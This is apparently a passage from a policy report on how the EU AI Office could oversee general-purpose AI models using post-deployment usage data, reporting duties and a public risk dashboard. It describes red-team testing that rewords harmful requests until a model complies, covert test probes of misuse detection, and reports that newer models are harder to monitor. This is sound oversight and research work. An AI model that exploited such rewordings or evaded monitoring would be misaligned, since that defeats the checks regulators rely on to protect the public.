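Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to check this work. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require developers to correct problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says the Office can also fine a company for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission may interview companies' staff and has opened a tool for whistleblowers. Mätzler notes that the Office has also set up a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Those businesses could report faults and dependence that developers never see.

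More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests for information in the first round, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these requests concerned copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. The total is therefore not a count of companies whose risk assessments the Office examined. The safety questions covered protection against theft of the model, access for outside evaluators, and how the developers monitor use after release.

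A company can describe its monitoring in detail without revealing what it found. Nothing in the public accounts of the first requests suggests that the Office asked which hospitals or banks depend on each model. The follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November went further. According to Uuk, the Commission asked about the number of incidents, the resulting changes to the companies' risk assessments, and reports that new models are harder to monitor.

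The Office prefers to begin with less formal talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". These talks can be slow. According to The Next Web, the EU had been asking Anthropic for months to share its Mythos model before the company agreed in June. Talks may also produce too little information. Bot Mutiny relays that the Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

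It is unclear whether the Office has enough staff to analyse the answers. Fortune reported that it was adding 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that in 2025 the chairs who had drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, and that the policy group Pour Demain has since recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups also warned EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify those statements, including evaluation results.

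### A risk rating without usage data

The Systemic Risk Index is a public dashboard for comparing models, but its ratings include no post-deployment data. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes the September 2026 version, which rates 18 models on the Code's four fixed risks using 1,188 test items from 19 published benchmarks.

The team first gave each model the items in their original form, but left those results out of the ratings because the models might have seen the published tests in training. It then reworded each request in several ways without changing the harm involved, and placed the request in a simulated job with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. Users can choose either the average over all these versions or a worst-case score, which counts only the model's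 lowest result on each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. They are the better guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.

Users can also give weight to a model's general ability. If s is the safety score, c the capability score and w the chosen weight, the rating is

s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

A model with s = 80 and c = 60 scores 80 when capability has no weight (w = 0), about 57 at w = 0.5 and 40 at w = 1. The ranking of models can therefore depend on the choice of w, which has no correct value.

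No setting on the dashboard accounts for how many people use a model. Suppose one model complies with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and receives a million of them a month, while another complies with 1 in 100 but receives only 10,000. The first would score better on a benchmark of harmful compliance, but it gives 1,000 harmful answers a month and the second gives 100. The dashboard also can't show whether ten neighbouring hospitals use the same model.

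The dashboard has advantages over usage data because its tests are the same for every company, its code and results are public, and nobody has to wait for harm to occur. Emmerson and colleagues say that it is not a complete measure of systemic risk or of compliance with the law, but readers may miss that point. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood whether a higher or lower score was better, but only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent.

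### Who can act on the data?

Post-deployment data supports different decisions for each group, and each lacks something that another group holds or that nobody has collected.

| Who | What they can decide | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether to widen, restrict or withdraw access, and which safeguard to repair | What happens to users afterwards, and how far customers depend on the model |
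| The AI Office | Whether a developer's assessment is good enough, and whether to demand changes | Comparable figures from all developers, and the means to verify them |
| Sector regulators, such as those for health or banking | Which suppliers to inspect, and who needs a tested fallback | A record of the models behind the products that their sector buys |
| Businesses that buy models | Which product to choose, and where to keep a human check | Error rates on their own tasks, and how many others share their fallback |
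| Independent researchers | Whether a company's conclusions stand up | Business traffic, long records of the same users, and links to outcomes |

At the rate used earlier, a pharmacy chain with 100,000 conversations about medicines a month would see about one dangerous answer a month and one hospital admission roughly every four years. These are too few for the chain to learn from its own records which questions are risky. If the developer's pooled data showed that questions about drug interactions make up 5% of conversations but produce 80% of dangerous answers, the chain could send only those questions to a pharmacist. It would then pay for 5,000 human answers a month instead of 100,000 and still avoid most of the harm.

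Barrett and colleagues propose that each company be responsible for the parts of risk assessment where it has better information or abilities than others in the chain. That works well for the model's general faults, which the developer can test for, and for the assistant's instructions, which the software company wrote. But it doesn't settle who should assess how much a whole region's hospitals depend on one model, since no company in the chain can see that. A public body would have to gather that information.

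That body could be an existing authority rather than a new AI regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests that existing authorities could deal with many of the harms that a reporting system reveals, sometimes without new powers over AI. A medicines regulator, for example, could warn pharmacies about an AI assistant's advice on ibuprofen, but only if it hears about the advice. Reports made to an AI regulator therefore need to reach the other authorities.

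The Code normally requires developers to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not usually delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators can use this access to test how a model would respond to a given request, but the Code does not give them usage data, so only the companies know how often people make such requests.

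### Should companies have to share?

Stein and colleagues see voluntary sharing as the less burdensome and more flexible approach. Officials can ask for one figure, find out whether it is useful, and ask for a better one if it isn't. But the companies with the worst results have the least reason to volunteer them. A legal duty covers every company, but it works only if officials know enough to ask for the right figures, and a badly chosen figure is much harder to change once it is in a law.

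A reporting threshold based on a model's number of users or business customers makes more sense for tracking dependence than one based on the computing power used to train it. A duty that applied only above the AI Act's computing threshold would miss an older model that thousands of firms rely on. Stein and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU.

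Once a host knows which sector each customer belongs to, it can total each sector's monthly requests at little cost, because it already counts requests for billing. Studying what people use a model for costs more, mainly because it needs staff to design the questions and check the answers. Officials also need people to analyse the results. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality unless companies have a reason to do it well, and that independent groups can't replace it without money and access.

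Privacy is a strong argument against making companies hand over conversations, but not against making them report totals.

Companies that report misuse may benefit from not finding it. Suppose developer A has 1,000 cases of misuse and developer B has 2,000. A catches 90% of its cases and reports 900, while B catches 30% and reports 600. B looks safer, although it has twice as much misuse and misses 1,400 cases, compared with A's 100. Mandatory reporting would strengthen this incentive if regulators or journalists treated a high count as a sign of failure, because A could improve its reputation by switching off half its detectors.

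Regulators can reduce that incentive by also asking for the detection rate. An independent evaluator could send each service a set of requests that break its rules and record how many the company catches. Dividing the reported cases by that rate gives 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000 for A and 600 ÷ 0.3 = 2,000 for B, which correctly ranks B above A. The test requests would have to resemble real misuse, and the company must not be able to recognise them as tests. Regulators could then penalise poor detection instead of high counts.

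The best arrangement is probably a mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting. Companies should have to report a few totals that are easy to collect: requests by sector, hours of downtime, and cases of misuse together with the tested detection rate. Detailed studies of conversations, done with users' consent or strong privacy protection, can remain voluntary while researchers are still learning which questions are useful. Regulators also need to check the compulsory figures, and can start by comparing them with one another. If a host reports very few requests from hospitals, but several hospital software suppliers each report millions through that host, at least one of the reports is wrong.
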